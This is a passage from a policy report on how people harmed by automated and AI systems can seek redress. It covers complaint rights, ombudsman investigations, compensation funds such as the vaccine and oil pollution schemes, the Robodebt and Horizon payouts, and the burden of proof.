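| **GDPR (EU)** | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Human intervention, a chance to contest, information about the logic | The organisation that made the decision or score | Since May 2018 |
| **Data (Use and Access) Act (UK)** | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to comment and contest, human intervention | The organisation that made the decision | Since 5 February 2026 |
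| **AI Act, Article 85** | Any suspected breach of the Act | Consideration of the complaint | The market surveillance authority | Since 2 August 2026 |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | Decisions based on a high-risk system, with or without a human | An explanation | The deployer | In practice from 2 December 2027 |

Some countries have also been slow to name the authorities that take complaints. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the European Commission of a single contact point. After the July amendments, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* counted only five that had done so (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) and three more that were awaiting final national decisions.

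The Commission's AI Office can act on Article 85 complaints about systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company group developed, and about AI within the largest platforms. Grok probably qualifies on both counts. The Office can demand documents, inspect premises and order the company to keep its data. It can also fine companies for breaches outside the Act's usual list, so it can penalise a company for refusing an explanation, which national authorities may be unable to do. The fines go into the EU budget.

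### How an ombudsman investigates

An ombudsman's procedure is inquisitorial, meaning the investigator decides what evidence the case needs and obtains it. If the organisation does not put things right itself, the complainant sends the ombudsman a short account and does not need a lawyer to do so. A case handler checks that the scheme covers the complaint. An investigator then asks the organisation for its file, questions both sides and usually lets them comment on a provisional view.

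The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates English councils, has the same power as the High Court to compel witnesses and documents. It looks for maladministration, such as delay, bad advice, inadequate reasons or a failure to consider relevant evidence. A council can commit these faults without breaking any law, so the ombudsman can help people who would lose in court. It cannot overturn a decision just because it would have decided differently, and it can only recommend remedies. Councils nearly always follow its recommendations, partly because the ombudsman can publish a report that elected councillors then have to consider.

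The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, cannot make binding decisions either. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that in 2025 the institutions followed 89% of the solutions she proposed during inquiries and 78% of the improvements she suggested at the end. Public bodies answer to parliaments and care about criticism. A private lender, or a foreign AI company that has no business relationship with the complainant, has less reason to follow a recommendation.

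The UK Financial Ombudsman Service was designed for complaints against private companies. It decides what is "fair and reasonable", considering the law, the regulator's rules and good industry practice. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's final decision, it binds the firm, and the customer can enforce an award through the courts. If the customer rejects it, neither side is bound and the customer can still sue. The award limit was £445,000 for complaints referred from April 2025, and it rises with inflation. British Columbia's tribunal can award only C$5,000 for bad advice from a chatbot.

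Firms dislike the breadth of the fairness test because they can follow every rule and still lose. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that the Service should have to find that a firm acted fairly if it had complied with the financial regulator's relevant rules. This would make outcomes more predictable, but it would weaken the test where it matters most for AI, since software can treat people badly in new ways before a regulator has written a rule about them.

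| | Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | European Ombudsman | Financial Ombudsman Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investigates** | English councils and care providers | EU institutions | Financial firms in the UK |
| **Test** | Fault that causes injustice | Maladministration | What is fair and reasonable |
| **Outcome** | Recommendation | Recommendation | Binding if the customer accepts |
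| **Who pays** | The state | The EU budget | The firms, through a levy and case fees |

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a £5,000 loan and the lender's software refuses her. The refusal is based on a credit agency's data, so UK consumer credit law requires the lender to tell her this and name the agency. She gets her free credit report and finds an unpaid debt that belongs to a previous tenant with a similar name.

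She asks the lender for a human review and sends proof of the mistake. A member of staff replies that her score is below the cut-off. She needs the money, so she borrows it elsewhere at 20%. She complains to the first lender, which has eight weeks to send a final response. She then has six months to take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

The investigator would ask for the application, the agency's data, the score, the cut-off and the reviewer's notes. If the lender worries that applicants will game its scoring once they know how it works, the Service's rules let an ombudsman accept evidence in confidence and give the complainant only a summary. She would then have to trust the investigator about anything the summary leaves out.

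The software's first refusal was probably not the lender's fault, since a lender can normally rely on a credit agency's records. The lender is more likely to be at fault for the human review, because the reviewer had proof of the error and only repeated the score. The ombudsman could tell the lender to reassess the applicant without the false debt, but would be unlikely to make it grant the loan, as lenders may choose whom they lend to.

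Her compensation depends on that reassessment. If her corrected score passes, she has lost the difference between repaying about £156 a month at 8% and about £182 at 20%, or roughly £924 over three years. The ombudsman might add around £150 for distress, making about £1,074 in all. If her corrected score still fails, the mistake did not lose her a loan, and she might receive only the £150. The lender must therefore be able to rerun her application on its system as it stood on that day.

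The case would probably take several months from complaint to decision, and longer if either side asked an ombudsman to review the investigator's view. If the borrower accepts the award, she normally cannot sue for more over the same complaint. She would also need to get the credit agency to correct its record, or the next lender's software will refuse her too.

The Service would help her much less if the data were right and the lender had a strict cut-off. It would also struggle to discover whether the cut-off disadvantages an ethnic group, because that requires comparing many applicants and the investigator has one file. Outside finance, many people have no equivalent scheme. Someone in Britain whose job application is rejected by a company's software has to bring and pursue her own case at an employment tribunal.

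### What investigators can see

The New South Wales Ombudsman examined an automated system after people complained that their bank accounts had been emptied, and described the case in *The new machinery of government* (2021). Revenue NSW, the Australian state's debt collector, used software to order banks to pay unpaid fines out of people's accounts. The number of orders rose from under 7,000 a year to more than 1.6 million in less than a decade. Some people lost welfare payments they needed to live on. After the ombudsman raised the complaints, Revenue NSW began to leave a minimum sum in each account.

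The ombudsman then asked whether the software could lawfully make these orders at all, a question no individual complainant had been in a position to ask. The statute gave the decision to an official, who had to be satisfied of certain facts. Barristers advised the ombudsman that software could not form that view on the official's behalf. Revenue NSW had since added a staff member who approved orders in bulk after seeing summary figures, but the barristers doubted that this was enough.

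The ombudsman could see how the process worked because the agency had to answer its questions. It could not declare the orders invalid, which only a court can do. It also could not tell how many other agencies were running similar systems, because none had to report them. When it later surveyed the state's agencies and councils, they disclosed more than 200 systems in use or planned.

A Finnish case is closer to the refused loan. In 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase and at first gave him no reasons. He went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who took the case to the national discrimination tribunal. The company scored applicants by sex, first language, age and place of residence, giving fewer points to groups in which bad credit records were more common. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers.

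Because the method used points, the tribunal could test the effect of changing one attribute at a time. The man would have received the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish. The company had not considered his income or financial position, so the records contained nothing about them. In 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000 if the company continued it.

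Modern credit models are harder to interpret than a table of points, but an investigator can test them in much the same way, by running the application again with one input changed. The EU Court accepted this kind of comparison as an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The test works only if the company still has the model and the original data, which is one reason for the AI Act's logging duties. An ombudsman also needs staff who can tell whether the company ran the test fairly.

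### Proposals for a new body

In Britain the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI law and a single regulator. Its report, published on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry launched in July 2025, makes 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions (Rijo 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Several of the recommendations would help complainants before they reach any ombudsman. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and for what purpose. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and every company in the supply chain would have to check for risks to human rights.

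The Joint Committee on Human Rights blames much of the present difficulty on law that is "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but nobody co-ordinates them, so some victims have no route to redress. The Committee also argues that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Existing ombudsmen have the same gap in their powers. The Financial Ombudsman Service can question a bank about a score, but it usually has no power over a software vendor that sells only to banks.

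The proposed regulator would be the central contact point for concerns about AI and could write codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing. But a complainant wants somebody to investigate her case and order a remedy, and the committee describes no duty to decide individual complaints or power to award compensation. Unless the law added them, she might give the regulator useful information and receive nothing, much as under Article 85.

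Ministers have not taken up the plan. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by the deadline for its response. The government promised legislation for the most powerful AI models in July 2024 but has not introduced it. *AI*, a briefing by Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse, says that ministers have instead announced a bill to strengthen regulators' duty to promote growth. It also describes an earlier bill by Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, to create an "AI Authority" whose work would include redress.

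New York City Council is considering a smaller scheme under Int. 919, *Establishing an office of artificial intelligence oversight* (2026), which would create an office within the city's consumer protection department. The office would run an online portal, answer complaints that someone had used AI in breach of consumer law, and recommend enforcement or refer complaints to other agencies. Council member Julie Won introduced the bill on 20 May 2026, and it is in committee.

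The office would be cheap to set up and would give people one place to complain. Its director could only recommend action, not order a refund, so it would not be an ombudsman. Its remit follows consumer law, so it suits a customer misled by a chatbot better than a tenant or job applicant rejected by software. If complaints rarely led to enforcement, people would soon have little reason to use the portal.

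Ireland's children's ombudsman, the OCO, investigates complaints about schools, hospitals and public bodies. Since November 2024 it has also been one of the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act. In its comments on Ireland's planned AI law, *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the OCO points out that the draft mentions children only in the OCO's own title. It proposes changes for existing bodies, asking for a complaints procedure that children can use, prompt notice of serious AI incidents, and money and access to technical experts.

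The request for experts has become more pressing. Under the AI Act as amended in July, bodies such as the OCO obtain a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must pass them on without undue delay. Previously they could ask for them directly. They keep any direct powers they have under national law, so the OCO can still ask a school for its records. But to learn how the school's software works, it may have to wait for the market surveillance authority, which has its own priorities.

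### One AI ombudsman, or stronger existing ones?

The best argument for a single AI ombudsman is that people do not know where to complain. A rejected applicant in Britain might need the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for a complaint about her data, the equality regulator for discrimination and the Financial Ombudsman Service for compensation. A single office could also notice when the same vendor's software causes problems at a bank, a landlord and a council. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee, compared AI to medicines, which have a dedicated regulator even though other bodies deal with some of the issues they raise.

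In February 2026, regulators gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights a different view. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said that AI "is not one thing" and that the government should first fund the existing regulators properly. She conceded that there were gaps, for example in social security. The tax authority had used foreign travel data to look for parents wrongly claiming child benefit, but in 63% of the cases the parents had not left the country permanently. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom wanted any co-ordinating body to delegate matters to regulators with the relevant expertise.

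They have an interest in keeping their own remits, but the argument about expertise is sound. An investigator who had never worked on lending would struggle to judge whether a credit cut-off was reasonable, however well she understood the model. Healthcare, benefits and school admissions each have their own rules, and most of the work in a complaint is applying them.

A single AI ombudsman would also face a problem of jurisdiction. It could accept a case only if AI had been involved, which the complainant often cannot find out, and the organisation would have an incentive to say that a person had made the decision. The Financial Ombudsman Service can investigate an unfair refusal without first establishing whether a person or an AI system made it.

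Existing bodies have serious weaknesses. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35% cut. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness said that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools. None of the three regulators at the February hearing could stop a new AI product from going on sale, as Computer Weekly reported. The 2025 Act will at least let the ICO require technical reports and compel witnesses.

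What an ombudsman can do may depend on its capacity, because AI is also increasing the number of complaints. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and said this was partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help with the EU administration. Inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492, or about one for every seven complaints, down from more than one in six. Many of the additional complaints were probably outside the office's mandate, since it has hired an AI officer and set up a taskforce to reduce such complaints.

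A new AI ombudsman would probably attract even more misdirected complaints, because its name would suggest that it handles any complaint about a chatbot. Yet the surge shows that AI tools can direct people to an institution they had never heard of, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner has struggled to reach such people. It would help if someone checked that the tools sent people to the right institution.

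The most practical arrangement for Britain would be to leave decisions with the existing ombudsmen and add a shared contact point for complaints, which would forward each one and tell the complainant who had it. The ombudsmen would share a technical team and have the power to obtain records from software vendors as well as from the organisations they already oversee. Parliament would still need to create a new scheme for recruitment, and perhaps for private renting, where people now have to go to a tribunal or court. The scheme's decisions should bind the company if the complainant accepts them, because an employer could ignore a recommendation with few consequences.

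## When should a fund pay instead of a defendant?

A compensation fund can pay victims when a tribunal has no defendant who can pay and an ombudsman has no organisation to investigate.

Shipping has dealt with this problem for decades. In February 2024 a barge called the Gulfstream capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, nobody has established for certain who owned it, and the tug that had been towing it escaped from arrest in Angola. In 2025 alone, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds paid about £4.9 million to people and organisations affected by the spill, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

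### The choices behind a fund

A fund's designers first decide who pays into it. Taxpayers usually finance a fund when the state caused the harm. An industry levy spreads the cost over all companies that sell or use a risky product, including the careful ones. In a settlement fund, the wrongdoer pays to compensate the people it harmed.

They also choose the event that entitles someone to claim, such as an injury after a vaccination. If a claims officer can confirm the event from a document, there will be few disputes. Causation is harder to establish, because many injuries have several possible causes. The fund can require each claimant to prove the cause, or the law can presume it whenever the facts match a published list.

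A fixed tariff pays everyone in a category the same sum. Individual assessment is fairer to the people who lost most, but it takes longer and costs more, so many schemes let claimants choose between the two.

A fund may require claimants to give up the right to sue, which is often why an industry accepts a levy. The fund may also be allowed to take over the victim's claim and recover what it paid from the wrongdoer. If it can't, a careless company may pay no more than a careful one.

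### The US vaccine programme

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine market. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes it as a no-fault scheme in which the injured person petitions against the US health secretary, not the manufacturer. Officials called special masters in the US Court of Federal Claims decide the petitions.

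The money comes from an excise tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents. A claimant must go to the programme before suing a manufacturer. She can reject its award and sue, but the Act and later court rulings block most such lawsuits.

The Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine, with the period in which symptoms must appear. For example, anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, must begin within four hours of a tetanus vaccination. If the claimant's injury fits the Table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must prove that something else probably did. For any other injury, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

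HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the federal agency that runs the US vaccine injury compensation programme, counts 30,096 petitions between 1988 and August 2026. The programme has decided 26,670 and compensated almost exactly half of those, paying out about $5.6 billion. For petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the success rate was 74%. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury.

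The programme is slow for a scheme that does not require proof of fault. A petition takes two to three years on average, because the parties still argue about causation and the size of the award. Payments to lawyers rose from $21 million in the 2015 financial year to $64 million in 2025, while payments to claimants fell from $204 million to $143 million. In 2025 lawyers received 45 cents for every dollar paid to claimants. The average award had fallen from about $400,000 to $138,000, but each case still needed medical records and often experts.

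Under the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, HRSA pays lawyers even for many unsuccessful petitions, and the lawyers cannot take a share of the award. This is expensive, but it lets people with small claims find a lawyer. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers emergency products such as Covid-19 vaccines, does not pay lawyers. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and refused 7,855 of them (98%), and only 90 people had received money, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Legal help does not explain the whole difference in outcomes, because the programmes cover different products and periods, and the countermeasures programme demands stronger scientific evidence and gives people only a year to file. But some claims are refused because the claimant did not submit the required medical records, a mistake a lawyer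 can prevent.

### The oil pollution funds

The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds have paid £823 million for more than 150 incidents since 1978. Under international law, a tanker's owner must pay for oil pollution regardless of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and the owner's insurer usually pays. The main fund, which has 123 member states, covers what remains, up to a maximum. At the end of 2024 that maximum was about £211 million per spill, including the owner's share, according to IOPC Funds (2026). Thirty-four states belong to a further fund that raises the maximum to about US$1 billion.

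Any company in a member state that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea must contribute in proportion to its tonnage. In 2025 the Funds invoiced 261 contributors for over £62 million. Contributors need not have any connection with the spill. Trinidad and Tobago, where the Gulfstream sank, was one of 38 member states that received no contributing oil in 2024, so companies elsewhere are paying for the damage there.

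The Funds do not need to predict disasters because they keep a reserve for the first few million pounds of any incident and raise separate levies for large spills as claims come in. They approved levies of £30 million and then £15 million for the Marine Honour, which spilled oil in Singapore in June 2024.

Claimants must prove their own losses, but the Funds can simplify this. After the Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in February 2023, the Funds' joint office with the ship's insurer registered 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry. By the end of 2025, 36,873 claimants had received a payment. After a later Philippine spill, teams travelled between villages to collect claims, and fisheries experts estimated typical losses for whole areas.

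Claims from a 2018 spill in Rotterdam have moved much more slowly. By the end of 2025, the Funds had paid 19 of 44. The conventions cover only a "ship", and it has been difficult to decide when a vessel that carries both oil and chemicals stops counting as one. In 2025 the Funds had to amend their guidance on the definition again. A fund for AI would have the same trouble defining an AI system, probably much more often.

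### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used ordinary software with no machine learning. Beach (2026) explains its method, called income averaging, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight.

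Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 over 13 fortnights and properly claimed benefits for the other 13, when she earned nothing. The software would divide A$13,000 by 26 and assume she had earned A$500 in every fortnight. She would seem to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. If she could not explain the difference, the government would tell her she owed it money.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded most of the money in late 2020. A class action settlement that year provided for about A$112 million more, which Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes as similar to interest on what people had repaid. The court approved the settlement in June 2021, and payments went out in September 2022.

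In 2023 a royal commission published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two claimants applied to appeal against the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The court set aside the old settlement and approved the new one in June 2026. A fund that asks victims to give up the right to sue before they can see the records may have to compensate them twice.

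A person whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without giving any evidence. Someone who never repaid can get A$1,000 by proving some loss. Either can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The debt must have "materially contributed" to the harm but need not be the only cause, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Close relatives and partners of people who died can claim if the debt contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result.

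The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered. The fund has about A$440 million left for them after the court's deductions, an average of roughly A$3,500 each if all are eligible. The largest deduction, A$35 million, goes to the company that financed the appeal. The company had asked for A$71.25 million. People who neither registered nor opted out of the class action get nothing and cannot sue over the same claims.

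Fixed payments were due to start in October 2026 and individual payments should begin in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, so some people will have waited 13 years. The government is changing the law so that the payments do not reduce anyone's benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Without such a rule, the state could take back part of what it pays its poorest victims.

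### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is the closest of the three to AI. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by risk of error or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality raised a person's score. Officials checked the high-scoring applications by hand and often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake. Many families lost their savings, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

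The model selected families for investigation, but officials made the accusations, and harsh rules turned small errors into large debts. Proving how much of a family's loss came from the model would have been almost impossible. The Dutch scheme requires no such proof and pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, however the authority selected the case.

Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000, so the minimum payments alone come to over €1.2 billion. Parents with greater losses can ask for more, but many have waited years for an individual assessment. Some families were in debt because of the state, so an early flat sum probably helped them more than an accurate figure would have later.

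### The Post Office Horizon schemes

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, made by Fujitsu, that the British Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. It showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran the branches repay them. Courts relied on Horizon's figures to convict hundreds of subpostmasters.

The government and the Post Office had paid £1,666 million to over 13,300 claimants by 31 July 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). Lloyd (2026) reported in *Post Office scandal* that by October the total exceeded £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled. Wrongly prosecuted subpostmasters have until the summer of 2027 to apply. The government is also investigating software that branches used before Horizon.

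The largest scheme, for people who had repaid false shortfalls, opened in May 2020 for six months because the Post Office expected a few hundred claims. It received 14,609 claims. It later offered a fixed sum of £75,000, which more than 9,300 people have accepted, and paid about £120 million in top-ups to people who had already settled.

*Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (UK National Audit Office, 2026) compares fixed sums with full assessments. In the scheme for subpostmasters who had sued the Post Office as a group, fixed-sum claims took an average of 24 working days from complete claim to final payment, and full assessments took 147. From registration, the averages were 224 and 521 working days. Even with a fixed sum, most of the wait came before the claim was complete, so helping claimants gather information could save more time than deciding claims faster.

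Fixed sums also reduce legal costs. In a scheme for people whose convictions the courts overturned one by one, the legal work of running the scheme cost 26% as much as the redress it paid. In a later scheme, for people whose convictions Parliament quashed together, the figure was 1%, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). The later scheme has a fixed offer of £600,000, and its claimants did not have to show that their convictions were unsafe. It also benefited from work on the earlier cases, so the fixed offer explains only part of the difference.

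The largest scheme lacked independence because the Post Office itself ran it, so victims had to apply to the organisation that had accused them. The public inquiry, like the National Audit Office in 2024, recommended a standing public body to run compensation schemes. Ministers replied that they could not create one in time to take over the existing schemes, which is a good reason to create it before another scandal.

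British taxpayers are paying the compensation for the Horizon scandal. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged Fujitsu, which supplied the software, to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). An AI compensation fund that hopes to recover money from a software supplier should have a legal right to do so from the start, rather than depend on the supplier's sense of obligation.

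| | US vaccine programme | Oil pollution funds | Second Robodebt settlement | Horizon schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Vaccine buyers and makers, through a tax | Companies that receive oil by sea | The government that caused the harm | Taxpayers |
| **What entitles a person to claim** | An injury after a listed vaccine | Damage from a tanker spill | A debt based on income averaging | A false shortfall or a conviction |
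| **Causation** | Presumed for injuries on the Table | The claimant links the loss to the spill | Assumed for people who repaid, if they take the fixed payment | Light evidence for fixed sums |
| **Amount** | Individual | Individual, up to a limit per spill | Fixed or individual | Fixed or individual |
| **Right to sue** | Only after using the programme | Kept | Lost unless the person opted out | Generally ends with a final settlement |
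| **Recovery from others** | Little scope, since the Act shields makers | The Funds can pursue the shipowner | Not needed | No payment from Fujitsu by June 2026 |

### Proposals for an AI fund

No country appears to have created a general compensation fund for harm caused by AI. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for damage that no policy covered. It also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who contributed to a fund. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission saw a role for funds where the technology that caused the harm was unidentified or uninsured. The international oil pollution funds took a similar approach to the Gulfstream spill.

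In 2018 the American law professor Tracy Hresko Pearl proposed a fund for people injured by self-driving cars, drawing on the vaccine programme. A fund suits car crashes fairly well because a crash leaves physical evidence, doctors can describe the injuries, and a levy can apply to each vehicle sold. It suits false sentences in search summaries less well, because they have none of these advantages.

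The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) proposes that US state attorneys general and judges direct money from technology settlements towards preventing harm, through digital literacy, independent research and enforcement. It compares emerging AI harms, such as deepfake bullying, to a public health crisis that individual injury claims cannot capture. This spending would help future users, but the people whose injuries led to the settlement might receive nothing. One fund could pay for both compensation and prevention if its rules required it to pay victims first.

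### Objections to a fund

The most serious objection is that a fund weakens the incentive to prevent harm. If every provider pays the same percentage of revenue, xAI would gain almost nothing from adding the safeguards that its rivals already have, because reducing claims against it would barely lower its own levy. The Federation of American Scientists points out that even a direct penalty may not deter a large company. Facebook's share price rose after it agreed to pay $5 billion to the US government in 2019.

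A fund can answer part of this objection by charging more to providers whose systems generate more successful claims, as insurers do with accident-prone drivers, and by recovering the full cost of a claim from a provider that ignored known risks. Both measures require the fund to trace an output to a system, which isn't always possible. A general levy would have to cover claims over untraceable outputs.

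Many AI injuries are hard to define. Even the vaccine programme has had trouble with this. In the 2011 and 2012 financial years it dismissed 4,342 petitions, more than in the following 13 years combined. Most came from families who believed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, a theory the special masters had rejected in test cases. An AI fund that covered "psychological harm from a chatbot" could face a similar rush of claims, with no equivalent of the Vaccine Injury Table to sort them. Claims about a nude image of a recognisable person or a written decision based on a wrong record would be much easier to check.

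Fraud may be worse than in earlier schemes, because the technology that causes the injury can also fake it. Someone could make a synthetic nude of herself, post it from an anonymous account and claim. Reimbursing documented counselling costs and lost wages would remove much of the temptation, but honest claimants would then have to prove losses, which a tariff doesn't require. A cheaper check would be to require that a commissioner or the police had already handled the case. The National Audit Office concluded that people who run compensation schemes have to accept some risk of paying the wrong person if they want to pay everyone else in reasonable time. That risk is easier to accept for a payment of a few thousand dollars than for one of £600,000.

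Nobody has found a good unit for the levy. Oil can be levied by the tonne and vaccines by the dose, and both units roughly track the risk. Revenue is easy to measure but tracks risk badly, since a company that sells coding tools to banks earns far more than one that runs a nudify app. Open-weight models are even harder to levy, because people can run them without paying the developer. A levy on the number of images generated would fit synthetic nudes better, if providers reported honestly. The oil funds depend on similar reports, and in November 2025 they were still waiting for the previous year's figures from 29 member states and one autonomous territory. Two states had never sent any. The Funds have begun to send invoices based on estimates, and companies have paid 99.58% of all contributions levied to date.

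### What would it cost?

Suppose an AI fund pays 10,000 claims a year at an average of $10,000 each. The claims cost $100 million, and administration at 10% of that brings the total to $110 million.

Large providers could easily afford the fund. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's was reportedly $10 billion, according to The Next Web. At that rate the two companies would take in $108 billion a year, and the fund would cost them about 0.1% of it. Sharing the cost with other providers would lower that percentage further.

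The 10% for administration is probably too low. The table shows what other schemes have spent per 100 units of compensation. The figures measure different things, so they are only a rough guide.

| | What the figure includes | Cost per 100 paid in compensation |
|---|---|---|
| **US vaccine programme, 2025** | Claimants' lawyers and their costs | 45 |
| **Oil pollution funds, 2025** | Claims handling and the secretariat | 23 |
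| **Second Robodebt settlement** | The administrator's maximum costs | 13 |
| **Horizon schemes to June 2026** | Lawyers for the schemes, and claimants' professional fees | 11 |

If the AI fund's costs matched the oil funds', the annual total would be about $123 million. With individual assessments and paid lawyers, as in the vaccine programme, it might reach $145 million. Even then, the two companies would pay less than 0.15% of their revenue.

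The number of claims matters far more. If one event harmed as many people as Robodebt did, and as many came forward, the fund would face 125,000 claims at once. At $10,000 each plus 10%, they would cost $1.375 billion, which is 12.5 years of the fund's normal budget and about 1.3% of the two companies' annual revenue. If all 433,000 people claimed, the cost would be $4.76 billion, which is more than 43 years of the budget and about 4.4% of revenue.

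Robodebt payments will average much less than $10,000. Compensation and administration in the second settlement come to about A$500 million after the deductions, or roughly three years of the AI fund's budget at 65 US cents to the Australian dollar. Horizon payments have been much larger, averaging about £125,000 so far. Ten thousand claims of that size would cost £1.25 billion before administration. A fund therefore needs a tariff, and probably a limit for each event, before anyone can set its levy.

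The number of claims could also jump without a government scheme. If one in a hundred of Grok's estimated three million sexualised images had led to a successful claim, the fund would have received three years' worth of claims in less than two weeks. It would have had to raise a second levy, as the oil funds do, or cut every payment by the same proportion, as the Robodebt settlement allows.

A fund financed by a levy on AI companies should not normally pay for an event like Robodebt. The Australian government was easy to identify, could afford the compensation and had caused the harm. If AI companies had paid instead, the government would have had less reason to check that its next system was lawful. The same goes for a bank that uses faulty credit-scoring software. Where the wrongdoer is known and solvent, a fund is better used to pay victims an advance and then recover the money from the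 wrongdoer. The Horizon schemes did the first part by making interim payments.

A permanent fund is most justified for synthetic intimate images. The event is fairly easy to verify, victims' injuries are similar enough for a fixed payment, and the person who made the picture often cannot be found or cannot pay. Singapore's minimum award of S$5,000 an image gives some idea of a suitable sum, though a fund would need a cap per victim, since one person can make thousands of images from a single photograph. A victim who accepts the payment should still be able to sue for the rest of her loss, with the payment deducted from any award, because a few thousand dollars is too little to give up a claim against a provider, especially before anyone has seen the provider's records.

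## What must a victim prove, and who holds the evidence?

Except for compensation funds, the institutions that help victims must establish some facts before acting against a company, and the company usually holds the records that would settle them. The law normally requires the person who complains to prove disputed facts, a duty called the burden of proof. A victim who cannot see how a system works, or even confirm what it produced, can therefore lose a good case.

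### From suspicion to proof

Singapore's online safety commissioner can order a takedown on "reason to suspect" that harm has occurred. The suspicion needs some basis but does not have to be more likely right than wrong. A financial ombudsman in Britain decides what is fair and reasonable and, if the records conflict, what probably happened. A tribunal uses the balance of probabilities, so the claimant must show that a disputed fact is more likely true than false.

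A court hearing a negligence claim applies the same standard of proof, but the claimant must prove more. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that she suffered damage, and that the carelessness caused the damage. In a product-liability claim she usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage.

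The standards differ largely because mistakes cost different amounts. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a complaint is justified. Acting on a bad complaint does an amount of harm *M*, and ignoring a good one does an amount *H*. Acting is the better choice when

p > M / (M + H)

If wrongly upholding a complaint is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the threshold for proof is 50%, which is the tribunal's standard. If leaving a nude image online is nine times as bad as wrongly removing a picture, a commissioner should act whenever the probability that the complaint is valid is above 10%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91% for a criminal court.

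| | What the victim must show | Who collects the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Commissioner** | Enough for a reasonable suspicion | The commissioner, mostly from the post itself |
| **Ombudsman** | What happened, in her own words | The ombudsman, from the organisation's files |
| **Tribunal** | Each disputed fact, on the balance of probabilities | The parties, under relaxed rules |
| **Product-liability suit** | Defect, damage and causation | The parties, with court orders for disclosure |
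| **Negligence suit** | A duty of care, carelessness, damage and causation | The parties, with court orders for disclosure |

### Why AI makes each element harder

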